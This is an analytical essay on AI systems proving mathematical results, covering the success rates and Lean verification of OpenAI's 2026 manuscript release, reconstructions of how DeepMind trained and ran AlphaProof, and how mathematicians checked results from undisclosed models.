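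theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a blog's report that "word on the math streets of SF" was that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems. Ten proofs from 500 attempts would be a success rate of 2 per cent. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result would have cost about $100,000. This is unreliable secondhand gossip, but readers had no better source for a success rate, because the ten proofs would look the same if OpenAI had tried 12 problems or 5,000. When Epoch AI introduced a test on unsolved Erdős problems, it likewise complained that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

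### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger collection and, this time, a denominator. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model, in a public repository that also contained statistics on the number of problems attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The counts that followed over the next five weeks use several different units:

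| What is counted | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | about 4,000 | problems |
| Solved or advanced | 372 | problems |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | problems |
| Published | 722 | manuscripts |
| With some Lean code by 12 November | about 325 | manuscripts |
| With Lean code | 290 | theorems |
| With Lean code that omits the main theorem | about 38 | theorems |
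| With the prompt and a summary of the reasoning | 10 | results |
| Withdrawn | 3 | manuscripts |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | proofs |

The 372 problems are 9.3 per cent of 4,000. That figure includes partial results, because the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" the problems (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. The rate of claimed full solutions is about 234 in 4,000, or just under 6 per cent. Either rate is very high for open problems, many of which had resisted specialists for decades.

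The counts of Lean proofs are harder to reconcile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which is about 325 papers. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues had given 42 per cent. If that is a share of the papers, it comes to about 303, and the difference could be code that OpenAI added in the meantime, as it had promised. If it is a share of the 372 problems, it comes to only 156, which is hard to reconcile with Xena's other figure of 290 theorems with Lean code.

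Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code proves less than the paper does and does not state its main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that these files stated the main theorems, and Xena's impression was that the company went ahead before some of the formalizations were complete. That leaves about 252 main theorems. If each belongs to a different problem, they cover two thirds of the 372 problems; if the count is of papers, they cover a third of the 722 papers. Xena does not say which count it used, and adds that nobody had yet checked systematically whether the formal statements match the papers, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

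Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier.

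People could not have read all 722 papers carefully in a day, or even in five weeks, so three withdrawals do not establish a low error rate. The number of errors found is a minimum, and it depends on how many specialists have had time to look. Further errors are most likely to turn up in the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code.

The manuscripts also depend on one another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either would invalidate the argument, just as one wrong sign invalidated three papers. The manuscripts are therefore not 722 separate pieces of evidence about the model.

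### Why 9 per cent can follow 45 per cent

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement, whose problem set they do not describe. OpenAI's systems are unlikely to have become five times worse between the two announcements, as a direct comparison of the rates would imply.

The choice of problems could account for the whole difference. Suppose a model solves half of the accessible open problems it tries and 5 per cent of the hard ones. It will solve 45.5 per cent of a list in which nine tenths of the problems are accessible, but only 9.5 per cent of a list in which one tenth are. A laboratory might easily start with a short list on which experts expect progress and then move on to every open problem it can find. The longer list would give a lower success rate but many more theorems.

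Other explanations are possible, and several may be true. The earlier work may have used much more computing for each problem. OpenAI said the average October result took about three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro, its paid service, whereas an earlier OpenAI effort had used 10,000 agents on a single problem. The two announcements may also have counted partial results differently. Without the two lists and the rules for counting, nobody can say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

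A problem's fame is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. According to Leech and colleagues, the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. That is a success rate of 18 per cent, about twice the overall rate, or higher if OpenAI did not try all 500. Famous problems may have a larger literature for a model to draw on, or OpenAI may have tried harder on them.

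### What "about 4,000" leaves open

With 4,000 problems, chance adds little uncertainty. The calculation that gave 22 to 96 per cent for the IMO gives roughly 8.4 to 10.2 per cent here. But this interval describes the list that OpenAI used, and a mathematician needs to know whether her own problem is like those on the list. She would have to know who compiled it, from what sources, and whether OpenAI had finalized it before the first run. The rate would be too high for her purposes if OpenAI had first removed problems that earlier models had failed to solve, and too low if it had removed problems they had already solved.

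The number of attempts and the time spent on each problem also matter. According to Slashdot, almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, but one prompt can be run many times, and repetition greatly helps a system with a small chance of success per attempt. The three-hour average covers only the problems with results. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the 3,600 or so others, and a model that stopped after ten minutes on those would be a different tool from one that worked on them for a week.

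The model's most spectacular result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, and it came with a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long. OpenAI says that the result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The result is still true, but the 9 per cent rate describes the standard procedure and does not measure how often the procedure used here works.

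Only ten of the results come with their prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning, so for more than 97 per cent of the 372 problems, outsiders cannot see what the model was asked. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the ten. If it chose the clearest or most successful, it was selecting from results that had already been selected.

Perhaps the most useful missing number is the share of the model's proposed proofs that were wrong. A model can fail by returning no proof or by returning a plausible false one, and the second wastes much more of a mathematician's time. Suppose the model offered proofs for 400 of the 4,000 problems and 372 survived checking. Then 93 per cent of its proofs were correct, and a user could reasonably give them some trust. If it offered 3,000 and OpenAI sifted out the 372, only about 12 per cent were correct, and a user without the company's means of checking would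 mostly be reading false proofs. The published success rate would be 9.3 per cent in both cases.

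## What did the 2024 outline leave out, and what did the 2025 disclosures add?

Readers can learn from a denominator how often a system succeeds, but not how it works. DeepMind outlined AlphaProof sixteen months before the journal article appeared. In the meantime, people who knew the research on theorem provers tried to guess the details of the method, and the archive of the Lean users' forum preserves their guesses. We can compare these with the article's abstract and supplement, and with team members' public statements, to see how much a well-informed reader can learn about a method from an outline.

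### What Lean users asked

Several Lean users wanted to know what AlphaProof did in one step of its search. In the thread that Wieser had opened, Andy Jiang assumed the search chose among tokens, the small units in which a language model writes. Jason Rute thought it chose among whole tactics, because Lean reports the remaining goals after each tactic, but gives no such result to assess after a single token. Utensil Song suspected from AlphaProof's strange syntax that DeepMind had let it combine any legal pieces of Lean, almost token by token. When Kevin Lacker asked the team directly, Wieser declined to answer.

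Rute also wondered whether each step was slow. Copra, an earlier prover, calls the large language model GPT-4 with a long prompt at every proof state (the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each). If AlphaProof worked like that, three days of computing might produce a fairly small search tree.

Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier provers, and Rute both doubted the reference to AlphaZero. In AlphaZero, a neural network has two outputs: a policy, which suggests moves, and a value, which estimates how good a position is. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and training adjusts the network towards what the search found. Polu had tried hard to benefit from this kind of search but had never convinced himself that it was better than expert iteration, in which developers sample many proofs, keep those that pass the check, train the model on them and repeat. He asked whether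 AlphaZero was "just marketing" and bet that simple expert iteration would be enough. Rute hoped instead that the label covered ideas newer than AlphaZero.

Rute could not tell what the system had done for three days. It might have searched one giant tree or many separate ones, or kept training on a single problem. Lacker quoted a sentence from DeepMind's post that answered this, which said the system had trained on "self-generated variations" of the contest problems. The sentence did not explain what the variations were.

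The last question was where the formal problems came from. Kevin Buzzard assumed a machine had made them up, because he doubted automatic translation was good enough. Wieser pointed to the diagram, which showed translations of existing problems. Readers also noticed that about a million informal problems had become some 100 million formal ones. Polu suggested the extra ones were intermediate goals from the solutions.

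The team answered questions about the contest, such as who had written the comments in the proofs, and questions that the post already covered. It said almost nothing new about how it had built the system. Nobody in the thread answered Van Doorn's question about computing power or Simone Castellan's question about how close the translator was to handling the mathematics in Mathlib.

### Three talks and a late paper

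Readers could learn the main points before the article appeared. In October 2024, Rute watched a recorded talk by David Silver, one of the project's advisers, and posted notes. According to the notes, each search step was a tactic, the team had translated each problem in many ways, and a separate program generated variants of the contest problems. Rute concluded that the new ideas all involved language models, which translated problems, generated variants and proposed answers. He wrote that the "workhorse" was still search and reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero.

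In April 2025, Douglas (2025), in *Talk on AlphaProof*, pointed to a recorded talk by Thomas Hubert, who hoped to have the paper out before the IMO in July. It came out four months after the IMO. In June, Davis (2025), in *AlphaProof*, asked whether somebody at a workshop could ask the AlphaProof speaker how well the policy did without the tree search and how the system scored on standard benchmarks. The thread contains no reply. The paper's supplement does not report how the policy did without the search either, although that result would be the best way to settle Polu's bet.

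### How DeepMind trained the network

AlphaProof is built around a neural network with three billion parameters, which is small for a language model of its time. The network's encoder reads a proof state, and its decoder writes a tactic as text.

Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof in three stages, starting with pre-training on 300 billion tokens of text. They used three million steps of 4,096 examples each, which is about fifty passes through the text if every example was full length.

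In the second stage, they fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that followed it. For example, if the state is the goal of proving that 2 + 2 is not 5, the tactic is `decide`. After only 500 steps, or about seven passes through the examples, the network could roughly predict which tactics people use in which situations.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on the translated problems, which numbered 80 million according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The training program kept up to 60 million pairs of states and tactics from AlphaProof's own attempts, 200 times the number the team had taken from Mathlib. The Mathlib examples still made up 10 per cent of the training material at this stage, presumably so that the network would retain what it had learned from them.

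A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker chose which problem AlphaProof attempted next, and half of the attempts were to disprove the statement. The matchmaker gave a weight of 1 to problems it classed as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones and 0.001 to those AlphaProof had fully proved. Disproved statements got a weight of 0, so they dropped out. This weighting concentrated the work on problems that were neither hopeless nor easy.

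The matchmaker also set how long each search could run. The first attempt at a problem was limited to 250 simulations, each one trip down the search tree and back. Every failure raised the limit by 17 per cent, up to a maximum of 16,000, which a problem would reach after 27 failures. Easy problems therefore used little computing.

### How the search works

The search starts with the theorem as its only goal. The network samples six candidate tactics, Lean runs them, and each one that works leads to a new proof state. The search then picks one of these states and repeats these steps until no goals are left or the simulations run out.

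Some tactics split a goal into several. AlphaProof's odd opening move in Problem 2, induction on the number 12, leaves a base case and an induction step, and the proof needs both. In the search tree, such a split is an AND-node because every branch below it must succeed, whereas a choice between tactics needs only one successful branch. Rute had assumed that AlphaProof would search for a proof of each goal separately, and the supplement's settings include one for AND-nodes. If two goals each have 1,000 possible approaches, trying them separately takes at most 2,000 attempts, while trying every combination could take a million.

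To decide where to look next, AlphaZero gives each move a score. In AlphaProof's case, the score of a tactic *a* in a proof state *s* would be

Q(s, a) + c(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here Q is the estimated value of the tactic, and P is the weight that the policy gives it. N counts the search's visits to the state, and n counts how often it has tried this tactic there. The search follows the tactic with the highest score. Each try makes the second term smaller, so the search eventually returns to tactics it has rarely tried. The factor c(s) is ln((1 + N(s) + c₁)/c₁) + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are constants.

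The supplement lists c₁ = 3,200 and c₂ = 0.001 for a formula of this kind. If AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's formula unchanged, the exploration weight c is about 0.08 after 250 visits and 1.8 after 16,000. A long search would therefore explore much further beyond the options it first ranked highest than a short one would.

Another setting limits the policy's influence on the score. Hubert and colleagues use a "prior temperature" of 200, which usually means raising each probability to the power 1/200. If the network gives one tactic a thousand times the probability of another, that tactic then gets only about 3.5 per cent more weight. The policy's influence comes mostly earlier, when the network samples the six candidates.

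A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but Lean accepts endlessly many tactics, so six candidates may not include the right one. Rute had mentioned two known remedies, which are to fix the number of candidates or to let the search return to a state later and sample more. He remembered that DeepMind had published a version of AlphaZero's search that allowed the second. The supplement's settings for "progressive sampling" suggest that AlphaProof used this second remedy.

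### What the value measures

In July 2024, Andy Jiang asked what the value could mean for a proof, since proving something useless does not take anyone further from the goal. Rute offered several possibilities, including the probability that the system can finish the proof and the number of steps remaining.

Two settings suggest that values are based on the number of steps left in a proof. One is a penalty of 32 for branches that the search has not yet visited, which would be far too large if values were probabilities between 0 and 1 but makes sense on a scale of proof steps. The other is a discount of 0.99. If a state n steps from a finished proof has a value of 0.99ⁿ, a state ten steps away has a value of 0.90 and one a hundred steps away 0.37.

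On this reading, AlphaProof's design favoured short proofs, as Adam Topaz, another Lean user, had thought it should. But the preference was weak. Two useless steps would reduce the value by only 2 per cent, which may be why the induction on 12 remained in the proof.

### Learning during the contest

For the hardest problems, the team added test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof generates and learns from "millions of related problem variants", according to the abstract by Hubert and colleagues. The training loop is the same kind as before, but all the variants relate to one contest problem.

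Three days after the announcement, Rute (2024) explained in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why this might help. If a system samples a thousand separate proofs, the last attempt gains nothing from the first. A tree search is less wasteful because its branches share their opening steps, but a branch still gains nothing when another branch solves a similar goal. Training lets one branch's success help the others because it changes the network they all use. Rute knew of only one earlier paper, on a system called TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

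A week later he found an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who gave examples of variants: the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

Problem 2, about the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, shows how such variants could help. If a variant sets b = 1, the two expressions become aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even and a > 1, dividing aⁿ + 1 by a + 1 leaves remainder 2, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. The two can agree only if a = 1. This variant is invented and much easier than the original, but its solution uses a + 1, which is the key number in the full solution, ab + 1, with b = 1. A network that has learned to prove the variant may be more likely to try the right idea on the original.

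The settings for this phase differ from those of the main training. The first attempt at a statement gets 125 simulations, and each failure doubles the number, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures, compared with 27 in the main training. Mathlib examples and samples from the main training make up a quarter of the training material, again presumably to stop the network from forgetting what it had learned.

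### Marking the guesses

| Guess in July or August 2024 | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One search step is one tactic | Rute | Right |
| The search chooses tokens, or nearly so | Jiang, Song | Wrong |
| Each step may be slow and the tree small | Rute | Probably wrong |
| The search treats separate goals separately | Rute | Right |
| The search can sample further tactics at a state | Rute | Right, as far as the settings show |
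| The value may estimate the remaining steps | Rute | Probably right |
| "AlphaZero" may hide simple expert iteration | Polu | Wrong |
| Expert iteration would have worked as well | Polu | Undecidable |
| "AlphaZero" may hide a very different method | Rute | Mostly wrong |
| A machine invented the training problems | Buzzard | Wrong |
| The extra formal problems came from steps of solutions | Polu | Wrong: they came from repeated translation |
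| The network learned more from Lean than from human proofs | Morrison | Right for the main training |
| Training on variants was the main advance | Rute | Undecidable |
| Useless steps gave the system time to "think" | Myers | Undecidable |

The readers did well, and Rute did best. But many of the correct guesses came from knowledge of earlier provers rather than the outline. Rute had called AlphaProof's combination of translated problems, search and reinforcement learning the standard pipeline. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) likewise describes AlphaProof as extending the approach of HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier prover, with a value network like AlphaZero's. Readers who know the field can fill in an outline when the system resembles its predecessors, but they could have inferred much less if AlphaProof had worked in a new way.

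Some of the wrong guesses contradicted the outline. Google DeepMind had written that AlphaProof searched over "possible proof steps in Lean", which made a search over tokens unlikely, and the diagram showed that people had written the original problems. The outline was less informative about quantities, and readers could not have worked out from it that the network had three billion parameters or had been trained on only 300,000 human proof steps.

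Joseph Myers suggested that AlphaProof's pointless steps might give it extra thinking time, as language models sometimes give better answers if they first write some filler. The training examples pair a proof state with a tactic, which suggests that the network starts afresh at every state. If so, a useless tactic would give it no extra time for the next one. But unnecessary symbols within a tactic, such as the stray `@@` signs that van Doorn found, could still work like filler, so Myers's guess remains open.

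### Which part deserves the credit?

In the interview, Kohli said that earlier approaches could not have solved these problems even with months of computing, which gives some support to Rute's view that training on variants was the main advance. The published solve rates cannot confirm that view, because the smallest computing budget with test-time reinforcement learning is 100 times the largest budget without it. Any improvement between the two could come from the method, the extra computing or both. A fair test would give both methods the same budget. The pattern also varies by subject. On the IMO problems, the solve rate in algebra rose more after the change of method than before it, while the rate in number theory rose less.

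The same gap affects the dispute about AlphaZero. AlphaProof does use a policy, a value and a tree search, so the name was more than marketing. In the abstract, Hubert and colleagues call the system "AlphaZero-inspired", a little more cautious than the 2024 wording. But Davis's question still matters because AlphaProof's use of a tree search does not show that it needed one.

In Wieser's thread on the article, Thomas Moulin asked about the two figures that seem to disagree on whether AlphaProof solved Problem 2. Nobody had replied when the archive was last updated, two days later. If the figures record different runs, AlphaProof solved the problem during the contest and failed on it another time, which would be normal for a system that samples its tactics at random. The medal would then have depended partly on luck or on the amount of computing, because without Problem 2 DeepMind's systems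 would have scored 21 points, one short of silver.

On the day the article appeared, Alfredo Moreira-Rosa asked in the same thread whether DeepMind had also tried AlphaProof on the 2025 IMO and withheld the results. That question went unanswered there too. *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* (Kohli and Rives, 2025) confirms that DeepMind's gold-medal score that year came from a Gemini model with an enhanced reasoning mode called Deep Think. If AlphaProof did attempt the 2025 problems, its score would be a useful second measurement.

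### What outsiders still could not get

When DeepMind published the article, it did not release AlphaProof's weights, code that others could run, or the 80 million training statements. It did release formal-imo, its collection of past IMO problems in Lean. In *formal-imo (discussion)*, Myers (2025) found a gap within about an hour. The file for Problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game with a liar, has `sorry` in place of both the statement and the proof. Wieser replied that the team had not thought a correct version was worth the time. He also said that DeepMind would correct mistakes and would not freeze the collection, so anyone who reports a score on it should name the version.

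DeepMind selected who could use AlphaProof. Two weeks before the article was published, it offered access to five research institutions, including Imperial College London and the Institute for Advanced Study. On the day of publication, it opened a registration form for "trusted testers". Wieser (2025) started a thread about the programme, *AlphaProof trusted tester programme (discussion)*, in which Emily Riehl asked whether AlphaProof could construct a definition and whether it could use earlier results from the same file, which anyone with a copy of the program could have checked in a few minutes.

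In 2026 DeepMind published many more results under the AlphaProof name, but it does not appear to have released the prover. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus and links to a repository with all its Lean proofs. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that AlphaProof Code agents had written over three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app's encryption. These are newer systems, so even full access to them would not let anyone repeat the 2024 run.

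### Rerunning, rebuilding and another route

An outsider with the weights and code could rerun AlphaProof on the contest problems. This would test whether the system performs as DeepMind reported, but not whether the explanation of its performance is right. Testing the explanation would require rebuilding AlphaProof from the description and training a new network. If the new system did about as well, the description would contain everything that matters. A prover of a different design can also solve the same problems, but this only shows that there is another way to solve them.

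Lean users were already interested in rebuilding AlphaProof in August 2024. Nikolai Bobenko asked whether anyone was planning an open version, like the ones volunteers had built of DeepMind's game-playing programs. Ralf Stephan thought many people were waiting for the paper. Rute asked what they would want from a copy, since a solver that needs three days on a lot of hardware would not help most Lean users. The supplement now gives many of the settings a team would need, but the team would still have to produce tens of millions of translated problems and a generator of variants, and pay for the computing.

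Several later provers are more open than AlphaProof, but none of those below is a reimplementation of it. Most of the comparisons here come from *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a paper on a system for solving research problems.

| Prover | What outsiders can use | How it relates to AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | The model | An extension uses test-time reinforcement learning |
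| Aristotle | A public interface run by Harmonic | Tree search with a fine-tuned model, plus informal reasoning |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | The program | A general language model with Lean tools |
| Leanstral | The program | An agent for large formalization projects |

Kimina-Prover's extension comes closest to an independent test of one part of AlphaProof, its training on a single problem. If such training also helps a different model, that would support Rute's argument, but it would not show how much the training contributed in 2024. Outsiders can also rerun Kimina-Prover itself, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues did when they tested it on corrected benchmark problems.

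Aristotle is perhaps the most similar in design, and anyone can send it a problem. But Harmonic runs it and can change it, so a different result next year may come from a different system. Numina-Lean-Agent's code is open, but *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes it as Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, with added Lean tools. Rerunning it exactly requires the same version of Anthropic's model.

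Numina-Lean-Agent and AxiomProver, a prover from another company, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Jiang and colleagues warn that these results are not directly interchangeable, because the provers differ in computing budgets, libraries and how people translate the problems. Still, a general language model that can call Lean now does very well on competition problems without AlphaProof's special training.

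### AlphaProof as an optional part

The best evidence on whether AlphaProof's method is still necessary comes from DeepMind's Nexus, where the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch as a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the difficult parts. It can then call AlphaProof to fill these in. On one Erdős problem about sums of numbers with restricted digits, AlphaProof proved three of four lemmas in ten minutes and failed on the last. Gemini broke that lemma into smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

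Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of the agent. The basic one uses only Gemini and Lean. Gemini writes a sketch, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini tries again. Another version adds AlphaProof. A third adds an evolutionary search, in which a cheaper model ranks the sketches and the program develops the most promising further. The full version has both, and it solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The researchers then ran the other versions on those nine problems, and the basic agent solved them all, though at a higher cost on the hard ones.

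This comparison favoured the full agent because the nine problems were the ones it had solved. No version could do better on them, and nobody tested the basic agent on the other 344. The basic agent still matched the full agent, which is strong evidence that AlphaProof had become a way to save money on these problems and was no longer essential. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around a language model. Their study has since appeared in *Science*, as ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026) reported.

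Other systems are even simpler. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, uses a single agent with a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows how much time and text it has left. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved an Erdős problem in ordinary language, without Lean to check its steps.

None of this refutes DeepMind's account of 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not exist then, and the two language models that Lemmata tried on Problem 2 in 2025 did not solve it without a hint. Reinforcement learning on translated problems may well have been the best way to get those three proofs at the time, though other methods later caught up.

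The basic agent may also have benefited from AlphaProof. In July 2024, Andy Jiang made what he called an uninformed guess that Google would train the next Gemini on AlphaProof's proofs, since they were an obvious source of sound reasoning. If he was right, the basic agent had learned from AlphaProof even though it ran without it, and its nine solutions are weaker evidence that the special training was unnecessary. Outsiders would need to know what Google trained Gemini on to check this.

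## How can outsiders check results from an undisclosed model?

People outside Google can't tell whether Gemini learned from AlphaProof's proofs, but they can check the solutions it found to Erdős's problems. They can also check larger results from 2026, many of which came from internal models that the companies have barely described. Mathematicians have confirmed a good number of these results without access to the models, by examining the proofs and trying to prove further results with them.

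### What each kind of evidence adds

The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 illustrate most of the ways to confirm a theorem. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. Each result therefore has a written proof for people to read and a formal proof that Lean's kernel can check.

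The certificate is the strongest evidence that the formal statement is true. As with AlphaProof's theorems, somebody still has to compare that statement with the published one. The certificate is weaker evidence that the written proof is correct, because a model that formalizes a flawed argument may repair the flaw or take a different route, and Lean checks only the formal proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a student who learns the argument from the paper cannot assume that a machine has checked its steps.

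Expert review covers part of this gap. A specialist can judge the written argument, check that the theorems it cites apply, and explain why the result matters. But the value of a review depends on how thoroughly the reviewer checks the work. For the chapter on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space, one reviewer recalculated the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) or about 0.6044, and got the same value as the model. This agreement is good evidence for the steps that lead to the constant, but little evidence for the other estimates, and the reviewer acknowledged that nobody had rederived all of them. Reviewers also change their minds. One of OpenAI's earlier First Proof attempts had seemed likely to be correct until specialists and others criticized it.

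An independent derivation is a second proof of the same conclusion, found without using the first, so the conclusion still holds if the first proof is wrong. For example, Zhou's pair of groups would still disprove Connes's rigidity conjecture if OpenAI's chapter had a fatal error. Zhou disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that work can be independent of OpenAI's project without being independent of AI. Related models may miss the same errors, so two proofs that both relied on them are somewhat weaker evidence than two proofs by mathematicians who worked separately.

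A stronger theorem confirms a weaker one that follows from it. The best example is in the chapter on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a lattice (a regular grid of points in n dimensions) nearest to a given point. OpenAI's model proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a lattice point whose distance from the given point is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest. Song later raised this factor to n^(1/8 − ε), where ε can be any small positive number.

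When n is a million, the first factor is about 1.035 and the second is just under 5.6. An algorithm that always came within 3.5 per cent of the smallest distance would also always come within a factor of 5.6, so if the looser task is impossible, the stricter one is too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, provided that both define the problem in the same way and make the same assumption, but it does not show that OpenAI's proof is correct.

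Finally, other mathematicians can test a proof by reusing its method. One of the ten chapters constructs a non-sofic group, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate in a certain sense. Within weeks, Fournier-Facio had used the same technical criterion to find a different source of such groups, and Kun and Thom had examined how the construction works and used it to build further examples. People who do this have to understand the mechanism, and they would have a fair chance of noticing if it led to absurd conclusions. But they may need only part of the original argument, and neither paper checks OpenAI's chapter line by line.

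An entry in a reference work adds much less evidence that a proof is correct. The online encyclopedia MathWorld has included results from across OpenAI's collection, but this mainly shows that its editor considers them worth knowing. Readers can't tell from an entry how closely anyone read the proof.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

The examples above come from an audit published in September 2026 by Mikołaj Sienicki of the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology and Krzysztof Sienicki of Naturally Intelligent Systems. They examined 18 single-chapter assessments by various reviewers, which together cover every chapter. Their main finding is that no confirmed substantive error in a principal result survives in these assessments, and they say "survives" because of Chapter 6.

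Chapter 6 is about parallel repetition, in which players play many copies of a game at once and a theorem limits their chance of winning them all. One step requires that, given that the players have won every game in some set D, their average probability of losing one of the remaining games is greater than a number δ. The manuscript writes W for winning and W with a bar over it for losing. An early review reported that the step had its sign reversed.

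The reviewer had worked from text extracted from the PDF by a program that dropped the bar. If the players win each remaining game with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.2, the true condition fails, because 0.1 is less than 0.2, while the altered condition holds. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had counterexamples, but OpenAI's manuscript did not contain that formula. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. A Lean file is plain text, so the formal version could not have lost a symbol in this way.

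The remaining reservation is about Chapter 8, which deals with a conjecture by Eugène Ehrhart about convex shapes in n dimensions. Under the conjecture, a shape has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its centre of mass has whole-number coordinates and its interior contains no other point with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, this limit is 9/2. Two reviewers found no error in the proof, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision. The reviewer who recommended major revision thought several analytic passages were too compressed to check completely.

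Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, which seems right, since the critical reviewer offered no counterexample and a missing explanation does not establish an error. Later work by Liu determines for which shapes the volume reaches the limit, but does not settle whether the limit holds.

The certificate helps more, because if the Lean proof for Chapter 8 passes the kernel and its statement is faithful, Ehrhart's limit holds whatever gaps the written proof has. The reviewer's doubts would then be about the exposition. OpenAI's repository lists no use of `sorry` in the principal formal results for any of the ten advertised results. But the audit takes that count from the repository's metadata and reports no new build of the Lean files, so it does not itself show that the proofs pass the kernel.

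The audit has other limits, most of which its authors state. They organized the review project, contributed to the assessments and took part in the mistaken review of Chapter 6, so they are partly summarizing their own work. They also used generative AI to help write and check the article. The 18 documents are not the work of 18 independent reviewers, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one assessment each. No one claimed to have reconstructed all ten proofs.

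For anyone relying on one of the ten theorems, the evidence for that theorem matters more than the overall verdict. For the closest vector problem, Song's stronger theorem is a better reason for confidence than two favourable reports. For Chapter 9, confidence has to depend mostly on the certificate.

### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and they had calculated with it for decades before anyone could show that it was mathematically well defined. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has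 a mass above zero.

Expert judgement matters more here than for an olympiad problem because the word "exists" is so vague. The formal statement has to list the properties that a quantum theory of fields must have, and leaving out a difficult one could make the theorem far easier to prove. A kernel cannot detect such an omission, so people who know what physicists and mathematicians have meant by the question need to check for it.

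A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticized OpenAI for not properly acknowledging the human research on which the proof rests. This criticism does not affect whether the proof is valid.

### Whether a result is new

Several AI results have led to disputes about credit even though nobody thinks they are false. All three assessments of Chapter 5 in OpenAI's collection, which gives lower bounds for computing a quantity called the permanent, judged the proofs favourably. The reservations were about how the work was described. The general tools were already well known, and the novelty lay in the special constructions that made them work for the permanent. The number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, quoted by theHigherGeometer, made a sharper complaint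 about examples found by Anthropic's model Claude. He thought it unfortunate that somebody else had to "reverse engineer" them to show that they used work by Elkies and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. The examples were presumably elliptic curves of high rank, for which Elkies and Klagsbrun held an earlier record.

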